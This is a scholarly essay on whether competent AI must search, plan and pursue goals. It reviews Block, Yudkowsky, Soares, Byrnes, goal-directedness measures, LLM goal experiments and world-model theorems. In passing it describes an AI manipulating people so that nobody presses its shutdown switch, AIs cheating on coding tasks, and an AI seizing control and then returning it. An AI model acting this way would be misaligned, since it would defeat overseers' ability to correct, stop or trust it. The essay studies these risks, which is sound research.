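In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used a table of this kind to argue against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in conversation. He imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side's remarks are sensible. Their machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the words exchanged so far and types the next sentence. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He estimated, by his own account arbitrarily, that 10^15 sentences of twenty words make sense and that an hour-long conversation contains about a hundred of them. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles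 in the universe. Block argued that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. For the same reason, a logically possible machine is enough to counter the claim that search is logically necessary.

A defender might deny that the table is competent because competence requires the right kind of processing. Block held that a system's inner processing partly determines whether it is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to him, instead attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour. This dispute matters little for the argument about AI, since the table's actions would have the same effects whether or not we called it competent. Defining "competent" to include search would also make premise 3 true by definition again.

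In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky replied by asking where the giant lookup table (GLUT) came from. He was writing about consciousness, but the question applies equally to competence. If each row offered two actions and only one was right, the probability of filling in every row correctly at random would be below 1 in 2^(10^30). The table's accuracy therefore needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that somebody worked out the answers beforehand. Yudkowsky compared the table to a mobile phone, which can talk about philosophy because there is a person at the other end. Block had likewise credited all his machine's intelligence to its programmers. Byrnes appeals to the same idea in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*.

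The reply makes it plausible that search has to happen somewhere if people fill the table by working out the best action for each row. But any such search happens outside the table and serves the programmers' goals. The programmers also had to foresee every situation to write a correct row for it, so the table is a poor model of competence in domains that nobody anticipated. A trained neural network is a more interesting case because nobody has to choose its responses one by one. Training can strengthen whatever scored well, much as evolution kept the bees that built good hives.

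#### Limited memory and computing power

Limits on memory rule out the giant table, so the claim becomes one about resources. The courier's map needed only 20 driving times to handle more than a million patterns of road closures. Soares has similarly argued that nobody can write down in advance what a biologist should do after every possible series of experimental results, because each surprise may call for new concepts as well as new steps. It takes far fewer resources to have a reasoner deal only with the results that actually occur.

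But search can be just as explosive. A planner that compared every sequence of 30 actions, with ten options at each step, would have to examine 10^30 sequences. Block considers an objection based on a remark by Newell and Simon, who wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion. A planner usually averts it by using learned knowledge of which few options are worth considering, and the better that knowledge is, the less the planner needs to search.

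A system with limited resources therefore has options besides storing everything or searching everything. A compact set of learned rules might cope with new situations without comparing any outcomes. Block himself suggested that a fairly small set of stored conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well in his test as most people. Conversation is a familiar skill, so this is little evidence of how such a system would do in an unfamiliar science. The claim about resources would be false if a system without search did as well in novel domains as systems that search, with similar memory and computing power.

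#### What training finds first

Training won't necessarily find the most efficient design. Training on human text might produce skilful imitation long before it produced search, even if search would take less memory. There might also be a compact set of rules that no series of small adjustments would reach. Evidence about which designs training finds has to come from systems that developers have trained, and what holds for one training method may not hold for another.

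Byrnes, for example, attributes the abilities of language models to imitation, so the models in use are not counterexamples to his view. A counterexample would be an imitator that made centuries' worth of discoveries in his sealed box, with nothing in the box selecting ideas by their consequences.

The conclusion can't be stronger than the weakest premise it relies on. Suppose that search is necessary for any system with limited memory, but that present training only tends to produce systems that carry their objectives with them. Objectives would then tend to come with competence in systems trained that way, and a different kind of training might separate the two.

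### Can any observation count against the argument?

Soares invites the complaint that nothing could count against his claim. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he admits that it seems "almost tautological" to him. He still offers it as an answer to people who ask when those who expected AI agents will change their minds, given that language models turned out not to want very much. He writes that to imagine an AI that succeeds at long tasks without starting to want things is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". Nobody could observe a contradiction, but an extreme surprise could happen and would count against his claim.

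His definitions explain the hesitation. Wanting, in his behaviourist sense, is returning to a target despite obstacles, and a long task requires reaching a target despite obstacles, so a system could hardly be able to do long tasks without wanting things in this sense. The link can still be useful to point out. The reviewer of the essay imagined one person who is relieved that language models don't seem to pursue long-term goals on their own, and an investor who is disappointed by the same fact. Any progress on the investor's problem will make things worse for the first person.

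However, the near-tautology extends only as far as premise 3. A language model in a scaffold that looks for another route whenever one fails already wants things in this sense, and its user can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Readers of the essay raised this objection and added that arguments about AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. One defender replied that Soares meant only to show that ability brings wanting, and that whether people can see and control the wants is a separate question. This seems a fair reading of the essay, but that question is close to premise 4, and definitions alone cannot settle it.

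A system might complete long tasks because it is accurate at each step, rather than because it is persistent. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, small gains in accuracy at each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a language model completes. If any mistake ruins the task, a system that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing 693.

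In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued that a theory about present training methods should make predictions about present systems, and that one with predictions only about a future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI every day in situations that were absent from its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Soares and Yudkowsky regard friendly talk as weak evidence about an AI's motives, because its makers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone, which is possible but not plausible without specific evidence.

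The charge is fair when defenders don't specify the threshold. Soares and Yudkowsky cite AI systems that cheated on coding tasks as support for their theory, so they can't dismiss good behaviour by equally capable systems on the grounds that those systems are too weak to matter. The comparison with cookies is less convincing, because people know a lot about why colleagues bring cookies, and nobody has rewarded the colleague thousands of times for seeming generous. The criticism also applies mostly to premise 6, the claim about which goals carry over to new domains. Researchers can test premises 2 and 3 on any system that does well in an unfamiliar field, without waiting for a superintelligence.

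A claim that is hard to test can still be true or false, as with a prediction about superintelligence whose only direct test would come too late to be useful. But people who cannot check a prediction are less justified in being nearly certain of it.

Soares made at least one prediction about the multimodal models that were then on the way. Suppose a model were trained only on data from before 1991 and asked what a superintelligent machine should do. He did not expect it to come up with the indirect answers that people proposed later, such as having the machine work out what humanity would want if it knew more. This prediction could clearly fail, but it mainly concerns whether a model can reach ideas far outside its training. If a model did give such an answer, that would not establish whether it had searched for the idea or whether it had brought a goal of its own. To test the conclusion,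 both sides would first have to agree on a field that counts as new and on what would show that a model had carried a goal into it, such as making the same choice when the prompt asks for the opposite.

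## What does it mean to call a system's thinking consequentialist?

Writers on AI risk use "consequentialist" in at least five senses. They may mean that a system chooses actions by forecasting their results, that it repeats whatever worked before, that it keeps reaching the same outcome despite obstacles, or that it cares only about how things end up. Sometimes the word also refers to the range of fields in which a system does any of this. A system can fit one description and not the others, so a writer who switches between them mid-argument can claim more than they have shown.

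### Forecasts and past results

By Arbital's definition, a system reasons as a consequentialist when it chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, as the courier with the map does. Likewise, a traveller who doesn't like airports goes to one because she wants to be in Oxford that evening and expects a flight to get her there.

Behaviour can also persist because of its past results, with no forecast at the time. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism. The Pong program, the rat in its familiar maze and natural selection are examples. A spider's web looks designed to catch flies, but natural selection produced it without any forecast that it would.

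Forecasts and selected habits lead to different actions when conditions change, as they did for the two couriers when the road closed. Natural selection lagged in the same way when people began to use birth control, so people still have the desires that used to result in children.

A process that makes no forecasts can still produce a system that makes them, so knowing how developers trained a model is not enough to tell whether it chooses actions by forecasting their outcomes.

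### Steering past obstacles

An observer can also judge a system from the outside, by whether it keeps reaching an outcome when something gets in the way. This is roughly what Soares means by "wanting" in the behaviourist sense. People talk like this about thermostats, as Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. We say a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm, whatever goes on inside it. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, accept this way of speaking if it helps explain and predict behaviour. Others, such as Jerry Fodor, have argued that a system has a goal only if it represents the goal internally.

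Systems can steer toward an outcome to different degrees. A thermostat keeps the heating on for longer if somebody opens a window, but it does nothing useful if the boiler breaks. A person who wanted a warm room might then call a plumber or light a fire.

Arbital uses chess to describe the other end of the scale. Someone who plays a far better opponent can be surer that she will lose than of any particular move the opponent will make. A weak program might habitually grab the centre of the board, which would help an observer predict its moves. Stronger programs drop such habits whenever they conflict with winning. A reader of the article wondered whether this leaves room for style, and imagined two superhuman programs, one that attacks like Mikhail Tal and one that defends like Tigran Petrosian. An expert could tell them apart without being able to beat either. This seems possible wherever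 several moves win equally surely, because choosing among them by style doesn't reduce the chance of winning. Two systems can therefore steer to the same outcome very reliably in different ways.

### Preferences about the way there

Byrnes's essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* calls a preference consequentialist if it depends only on the state of the world after a course of action ends, and ideally long after. Other preferences can depend on what happens along the way. His later essay *Foom & Doom 2* calls a mixture of the two kinds "impure consequentialism". For example, a traveller who wants to be in Oxford and also wants to pay her fare is an impure consequentialist, while one who would dodge the fare whenever this had no bad effects later is a pure consequentialist, at least about travel.

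Both travellers can choose a plan by predicting what would follow from it. In the formula u(f(s, p)) from the first section, the preferences are pure if the prediction f returns only the final state. If f returns the whole course of events, u can also penalize an unpaid fare. The search over plans works the same way in both cases.

Byrnes cares about this difference because of corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people switch it off or change its goals without resisting or manipulating them. He describes an AI that wants to make paperclips but also scores each plan by how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". This is not a preference about a final state, because an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could overthrow them now and hand power back later.

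Impure preferences are not automatically safe. One commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* objected that preferences about the path are still preferences about consequences in the physical world, and said that the AI researcher Alex Turner had found they could lead to even more power-seeking. The commenter gave the example of an AI that prefers courses of events in which it turns off if someone presses the switch. It can satisfy this preference by manipulating people so that nobody presses the switch, but its owners wanted a press to cause a shutdown. Byrnes himself says that control by humans may not be exactly the right concept, and that how an AI would apply it in strange situations is an open problem.

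### The five senses side by side

The remaining sense concerns how wide a domain a system can plan in, from the board for a chess program to the whole world for people. The ratings in the table are rough, and the rat is one that has run its maze many times.

| System | Chooses by forecast | Repeats what worked before | Reaches its outcome despite obstacles | Cares only about future states | Range |
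|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Partly: engineers kept designs that worked | Yes, for a few obstacles such as cold weather | Does not apply: it ranks nothing | One room's temperature |
| Chess engine | Yes | Partly, if it learned from earlier games | Yes, on the board | Yes | The chessboard |
| Maze-trained rat | Hardly | Yes | Only while the maze stays much the same | Does not apply while it runs by habit | One maze |
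| Language model following a prompt | Disputed | Partly, through reinforcement learning | Sometimes | No: prompts often restrict the method too | Whatever it can affect through text and tools |
| Person | Often | Often | Yes | No | Very wide |

No system in the table combines a wide range with preferences only about future states. The chess engine's only preference is about the result, but its range is limited to the board. People can affect almost anything, but they also care how they get what they want.

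### From forecasts to unlimited pursuit

Choosing actions by forecasting their outcomes is enough to satisfy premise 3, the claim that competence in novel domains takes search. Fears that an AI will resist shutdown and gather resources without limit also depend on the AI having preferences about future states that are strong enough to override its other preferences, and acting on them across a wide range of domains. Such preferences are dangerous because an AI can achieve almost any aim for the future more easily if it keeps running and has more resources.

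The argument can slip between these claims unnoticed. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to reduce waiting times. The AI forecasts the effect of thousands of staff rotas and rejects every rota that breaks the law on working hours, including some that would shorten the queues. It satisfies premise 3 just as fully as an AI that would break any law to shorten a queue. So the need for forecasts doesn't show that the AI will sacrifice everything else to its target. That conclusion requires a further argument that greater competence weakens such constraints.

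Another mistake is to infer from an AI's success that it forecasts outcomes. An AI that finishes its tasks despite obstacles could be relying on a large stock of reinforced habits, as long as the obstacles are familiar.

### Does hard optimization strengthen consequentialism?

Defenders of the argument reply that optimization tends to push a system from the weaker senses towards the stronger ones. According to Arbital, the first part of this shift may happen by default. Natural selection makes no forecasts, but strong selection for reproduction eventually produced people, who do. Strongly optimizing an AI might likewise produce forecasting somewhere inside it, because some of the most effective designs use forecasts.

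Attempts to design AI without consequentialist thinking may reintroduce it. One proposal is an "oracle" that only answers questions, but many of its supporters intend to ask it for plans. Another is an AI that imitates a person, but if the person plans, an accurate imitation has to represent the planning in some form.

Evolution supports the idea that selection on past results can produce systems that choose actions by forecasting their results. This step is not inevitable, since spiders and most other species have done well without long-range plans. Evolution is weaker evidence that optimization produces preferences only about outcomes. People are the most broadly competent planners that natural selection has produced, and they still care about honesty, loyalty and fair play for their own sake.

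In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes considers three reasons why AIs might become pure consequentialists anyway. The first is competition between AIs. He concedes elsewhere that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. But he expects a single AI to become dominant, and he thinks it could prevent rivals without being a pure consequentialist. The mathematician John von Neumann, like everyone else, was not one, and Byrnes is confident that an AI equivalent to a million very fast copies of him could stop any competitor from arising. This reply is weaker if several AIs of similar strength compete for a long time, because then even a small handicap could matter.

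The second reason is that an AI's preferences compete, and when it reflects on them, those about the future crowd out the rest. Byrnes has not seen a convincing version of this argument. Its proponents often picture the other preferences as rules that the AI resents and tries to evade, but someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all her intelligence to be one and doesn't look for loopholes.

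Byrnes takes the third reason, training, more seriously. Training selects for high reward, and a system that pursues reward by any available means may get the most of it. If reward depends only on outward behaviour, not doing bad things and not getting caught doing them are rewarded alike. He thinks that people's social instincts come from a different kind of reward, which does not depend only on outward behaviour. He disagrees here with what he takes to be Yudkowsky's view, though he added a note allowing that he may have misread Yudkowsky after a reader said he had.

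### Why fitting a utility function is not enough

An AI's behaviour alone may not reveal whether it has preferences about the future. But Yudkowsky has argued that an agent with such preferences should act as if it maximised a utility function, because otherwise it wastes resources by its own standards. In one of his examples, a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for a mushroom one, another to go back to pineapple, and so on. After 100 swaps he is a dollar poorer and has the same pizza he had after two.

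In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes argues that a customer who keeps paying to swap pizzas is wasting money only if he cares which pizza he ends up with. If he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, the money bought him entertainment. Byrnes is building on a 2018 argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. A utility function that can range over the whole history of the universe can fit any behaviour, even a brick's, so finding one that fits an AI doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

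An observer can say something informative only if she limits the utility functions she considers. She can require them to concern certain outcomes and not the system's own actions, or prefer simple ones. Then she can ask how much better they predict the system's behaviour than chance does.

### Measuring goal-directedness from outside

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a formula. They followed Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps to predict what it does. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a candidate utility function U, they consider every level of success that an agent could have at U, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a set of predictions that assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. For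 a single decision with n options, the score is

MEG = max over π′ of E[log π′(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where s is what the system observes, d is the action it takes and π′ is one of the predicted policies. E is the average over what the system does. With several decisions, the differences add up.

For example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end or the other, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The average for a coin toss is −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is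 equally unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid with a goal square in one corner, a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. When they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured policies that were optimal for each size. The score for the actual goal fell as the goal grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they used a neural network to find the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal.

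The measure is based only on a system's behaviour, so a mouse that has learned by reward to turn towards the smell of cheese gets the same score as one that forecasts where each turn will lead. The score applies only to the situations that the observer measured, and it depends on which outcomes the observer chose. With a rich enough set of utility functions, any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that computing a language model's score with respect to the text it writes would tell us little. They suggest that changing a system's situation may help to distinguish real goals from ones that only happen to fit its behaviour.

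Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such a measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the grid, all routes are equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about, and MEG gives both zero. Their more serious objection is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or claim the cheese for later. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Experiments can still rule out some descriptions, for example by replacing the cheese with other food, but they can test only the descriptions that somebody thinks of. This limit matters for premise 5, which depends on what counts as the same end in different fields.

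### Ability and effort in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate what a model can do from how fully it uses its abilities for a given goal. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of random choices and R* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its relevant abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring blocks would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. A less skilful model that could manage 17 cm at best would score 1 for the same tower.

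To estimate R*, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task. They ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. The models had up to five simulated blocks and a slightly inaccurate measuring tool, whose readings they could average over several tries. In some tasks the goal was to build the tallest tower, and in others it was to build two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, one action in five went wrong.

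Most models fell short of a full score. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

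The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. That trait may not be motivation, though. A model may score low because it is bad at combining skills that it has separately, although Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short. And the test measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a model could score perfectly whether it had no objective of its own or had one that the tasks never touched.

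Tests of how stable a goal is raise a similar problem. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a graded test by Chiappetta and Mahari. At the lowest level, a system's behaviour is purely reactive. At the second, it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and at the third, it keeps a goal for the length of a single context. A model could reach the third level with a goal its user typed a minute earlier.

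### Looking for goals inside the model

Some researchers have therefore combined tests of behaviour with measurements inside a model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through simulated mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, for example in games, and that the prompt did not fully override this. If so, the model has a small preference for keys that came from training and not from the task.

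Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map 82.5% of the time on average. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map, so some mistakes may have come from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. Part of this agreement could be chance, since there are only four possible moves and sometimes two are equally good. The evidence that the model uses its map is also weak, because changing its internal activity altered its moves only when they changed all layers at once.

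Sen Sharma and colleagues found stronger causal evidence in a language model that writes code. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of two to four small programming tasks and looked for signs of the next task in its attention heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from earlier in the text. Using 122 of these heads, they could usually describe in plain English what the model was about to do, with more than 90% accuracy three tokens before it began. When they copied the signal into its processing of a C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases, so the signal specified the operation but not the code for it.

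Such a signal represents a goal, which nothing in a thermostat does, but it does not show that the model compared outcomes, because the prompt had already listed the tasks in order. The signal persisted while the model wrote the code for a task, but the model apparently did not carry it forward from one token to the next. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task in its prompt, compares it with the code written so far and does what is left. When they intervened partway through a task to change what the attention heads read from the prompt, the model switched to a different task. They also found that models of this size did not reliably keep to a goal when they met an unexpected obstacle.

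## Must a system that copes with new situations contain a model of the world?

The experiments with mazes and programming tasks tested particular models, but a theorem can cover every system that meets its conditions, including systems nobody has built yet. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove some version of premise 2, the claim that choosing well in a novel domain requires predicting the results of actions. They assume that a system does well and try to derive what it must contain.

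### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to a system's state with an action. The state and the action together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome occurs every time.

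Suppose a hut has a heater. On cold days the hut reaches 20 degrees with the heater on and 10 with it off. On mild days it reaches 30 with the heater on and 20 with it off. A heater that runs only on cold days keeps the hut at 20 degrees every day, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. A heater that switches on at random gives a mixture of temperatures.

Conant and Ashby proved the theorem by showing that, in each state, all the actions the best regulator might take lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been the best. It could therefore take just one of those actions in each state without any loss, so the simplest of the best regulators is a function that assigns one action to each state.

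Conant and Ashby called such a function a model of the system. They concluded that designers of regulators have to make models, and that a brain must model its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival. But the heater's function has only two entries, "cold: on" and "mild: off". In the terms of the delivery problem this is a policy, like the memorised turns, and it contains no forecast of how cold the hut would get with the heater off. If the hut is so well insulated that it stays at 15 degrees without heating, a heater that never switches on is a perfect regulator, so even its constant function counts as a model of the weather, although it doesn't respond to the weather at all. The criterion also requires only that the temperature be constant, not comfortable, so a heater that kept the hut at 40 degrees every day would do as well as one that kept it at 20.

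Conant and Ashby conceded that some regulators are equally successful without being models in their sense, but called these unnecessarily complex. Their paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, and readers still disagree about whether it shows what its title claims. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, complained in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that it might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this definition of an internal model also fits systems that use none, so the theorem is not even evidence that capable agents need one. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows for chance in the outcomes, but this doesn't answer the objection to the definition.

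Wentworth also proposed a repair, a condition under which the smallest optimal regulator has to build an internal model of the system. The condition involves an information bottleneck, which limits how much of what the regulator has learned can reach the part that chooses actions. The courier example suggests why this might work, since a map takes up much less room than a stored route for every pattern of closures.

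Another response is to give up the claim that the regulator contains a model. Researchers in artificial life have built many simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, show that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can still interpret it in terms of a model. This does not help premise 2 much, because an agent can be interpreted this way without containing a model. Similarly, finding a utility function that fits a system does not help premise 3 much, because one can be fitted even to a brick.

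### Coping with changed conditions

Two later theorems use a stronger definition of a model, which requires it to make approximately correct predictions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know if it does well after its environment changes. They described the environment with a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities, so one can calculate the effect of forcing a variable to take a certain value.

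The agent in this setting observes some of the variables, makes a single decision and receives a score, called utility, that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret δ is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy. The environment can change through "local interventions", such as fixing a variable's value or shifting it by a constant, and through random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot practise under the new conditions.

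They proved that if the agent's policy is optimal under all these changes, the policies together determine the causal model of everything that affects utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model, whose probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The approximate model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

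The proof finds the changes that make the agent switch decisions. Suppose a doctor labels each patient as infected or not, scores a point for each correct label, and has no information about individual patients. To learn what share of patients she believes are infected, an outsider asks how she would label them if a treatment had cured a random fraction q of the infected patients. She says "infected" when q is below 0.375 and "not infected" when it is above. At 0.375 she must consider the two labels equally likely to be right, so she believes half the patients would still be infected after the treatment. She therefore believes the original share was 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 0.8. By asking similar questions about other variables, the outsider can learn which of them cause which.

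The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting the expected score. It applies only to agents that perform well under a very large set of changes. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the part of the environment that determines the score. The doctor's label, for example, doesn't change who is infected. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this assumption. With it, though, the theorem concerns judgements more than actions, while premise 2 is about the consequences of actions.

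### Pursuing new goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) lets actions affect the environment and varies the goal instead of the conditions. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

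They define a world model as a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities with bounded errors. This is a fairly strict use of the term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models that jointly predict future observations and actions.

A simple goal in this setting is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal puts simple goals in a sequence or allows a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot will choose whichever is more likely to succeed.

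The agent receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action, always the same one for the same inputs. Its competence depends on a failure rate δ, which plays the part of regret. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

If the best agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.5, for example, this agent has to succeed at least 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of any such agent, for n greater than 1, determines a world model with errors satisfying

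|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals, and for any δ below 1 it approaches zero as n grows. An agent that usually fails at very deep goals must therefore still have a very accurate model if it succeeds in some fixed share of the cases that the best agent could manage.

#### Extracting a probability from a robot

Suppose a robot in a corridor pushes a sticky door and gets through 30% of the time. An outsider doesn't know this number and can't watch the robot push, but he can give it goals and see its first action. He gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can show a green light and then get through the door on at most k of its next 10 pushes, or show a red light and then get through on more than k of them. After each push it returns to the corridor. The goal has depth 21, with one step for the light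 and two for each push.

The robot has to push ten times either way, so it can only choose which alternative to attempt. The binomial distribution gives the odds.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect robot shows red until k reaches 3 and then switches to green. The outsider divides 3 by 10 and estimates the probability at 0.3. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since with n = 21 and δ = 0 the bound allows an error of up to 0.145. A person's choices between bets can reveal the odds she assigns in the same way, even if she has never put a number on them.

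A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse alternative if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It might therefore show green as early as k = 2 (38% against 62%) or still show red at k = 3 (35% against 65%), but it must show green at k = 4. The outsider would estimate 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, all within the bound of 0.205. With 1,000 pushes instead of 10, the bound falls to about 0.02.

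The outsider can repeat this for every state, action and result to recover the whole model. The proof uses only about n composite goals for each probability, not every goal of that depth. Richens and colleagues infer that learning a fairly small set of simple tasks may, in principle, give a system enough knowledge to pursue any goal in the same environment. This favours Yudkowsky's argument, in his debate with Ngo, that competence spreads from task to task.

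They also tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171, for agents that had learned from 500 steps and received goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for agents that had learned from 10,000 steps and received goals of depth 600. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour alone. But because the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, the experiment is no evidence about agents built without one.

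### Which agents escape the result?

Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that this requirement does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Suppose the robot only has to choose which of two doors is more likely to open on the first push. If the doors are equally likely to open, either choice is optimal whether that likelihood is 1% or 99%, so an observer can't infer the likelihood from the robot's choice. More generally, for goals of this kind the agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely the action is to work.

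An agent may also not need to know about very rare events. If a door opens once in 2,000 pushes, the chance that it never opens in 1,000 pushes is about 61%. A perfect agent with goals of that depth will bet that it never opens, so the outsider will estimate its chance of opening at zero. An agent could therefore do well over long periods and still have a poor model of rare accidents.

The theorem also applies only to environments where the agent can always get back to any state. The agent can still fail a goal for good by missing a step in the sequence, but its mistakes are otherwise reversible. Goals also have no deadlines. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where mistakes are irreversible, such as the surgeon with an unfamiliar injury, and those are the cases where Premise 2 seemed most plausible.

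The two theorems also cover different kinds of novelty. The 2024 theorem covers changes in conditions, such as the closed road in the delivery problem, and the 2025 theorem covers changes of goal, such as the new destination. Richens and colleagues point out that changes in conditions can require more knowledge than changes of goal. Suppose an agent sees a barometer and the weather change together. If it knows how likely each combination of reading and weather is after each action, it can pursue any goal without knowing whether the weather moves the needle or the needle moves the weather. But if someone forces the needle to "fair", only an agent that knows the direction of the influence can predict that it may still rain.

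Neither theorem covers a new field, such as the hospital rota for which the courier had no training. The 2025 theorem assumes one fixed environment, and Richens and Everitt write that their interventions do not naturally represent some shifts, including a change in the set of variables. This gap is serious because the argument is mainly about new fields. An agent that does well in a new field might still need a model of it, but it could not bring all of that model from training. Richens and colleagues similarly write that in domains that are hard to model in advance, agents will have to learn by interacting with the environment, which limits how fast they can become competent.

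### Extensions in 2026

The 2025 theorem assumed that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. If the agent may randomise, its failure rate δ must be below one half for the result to hold. Otherwise it could choose between the red and green lights by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below one half, the error still shrinks to zero as goals become deeper, though the bound is looser.

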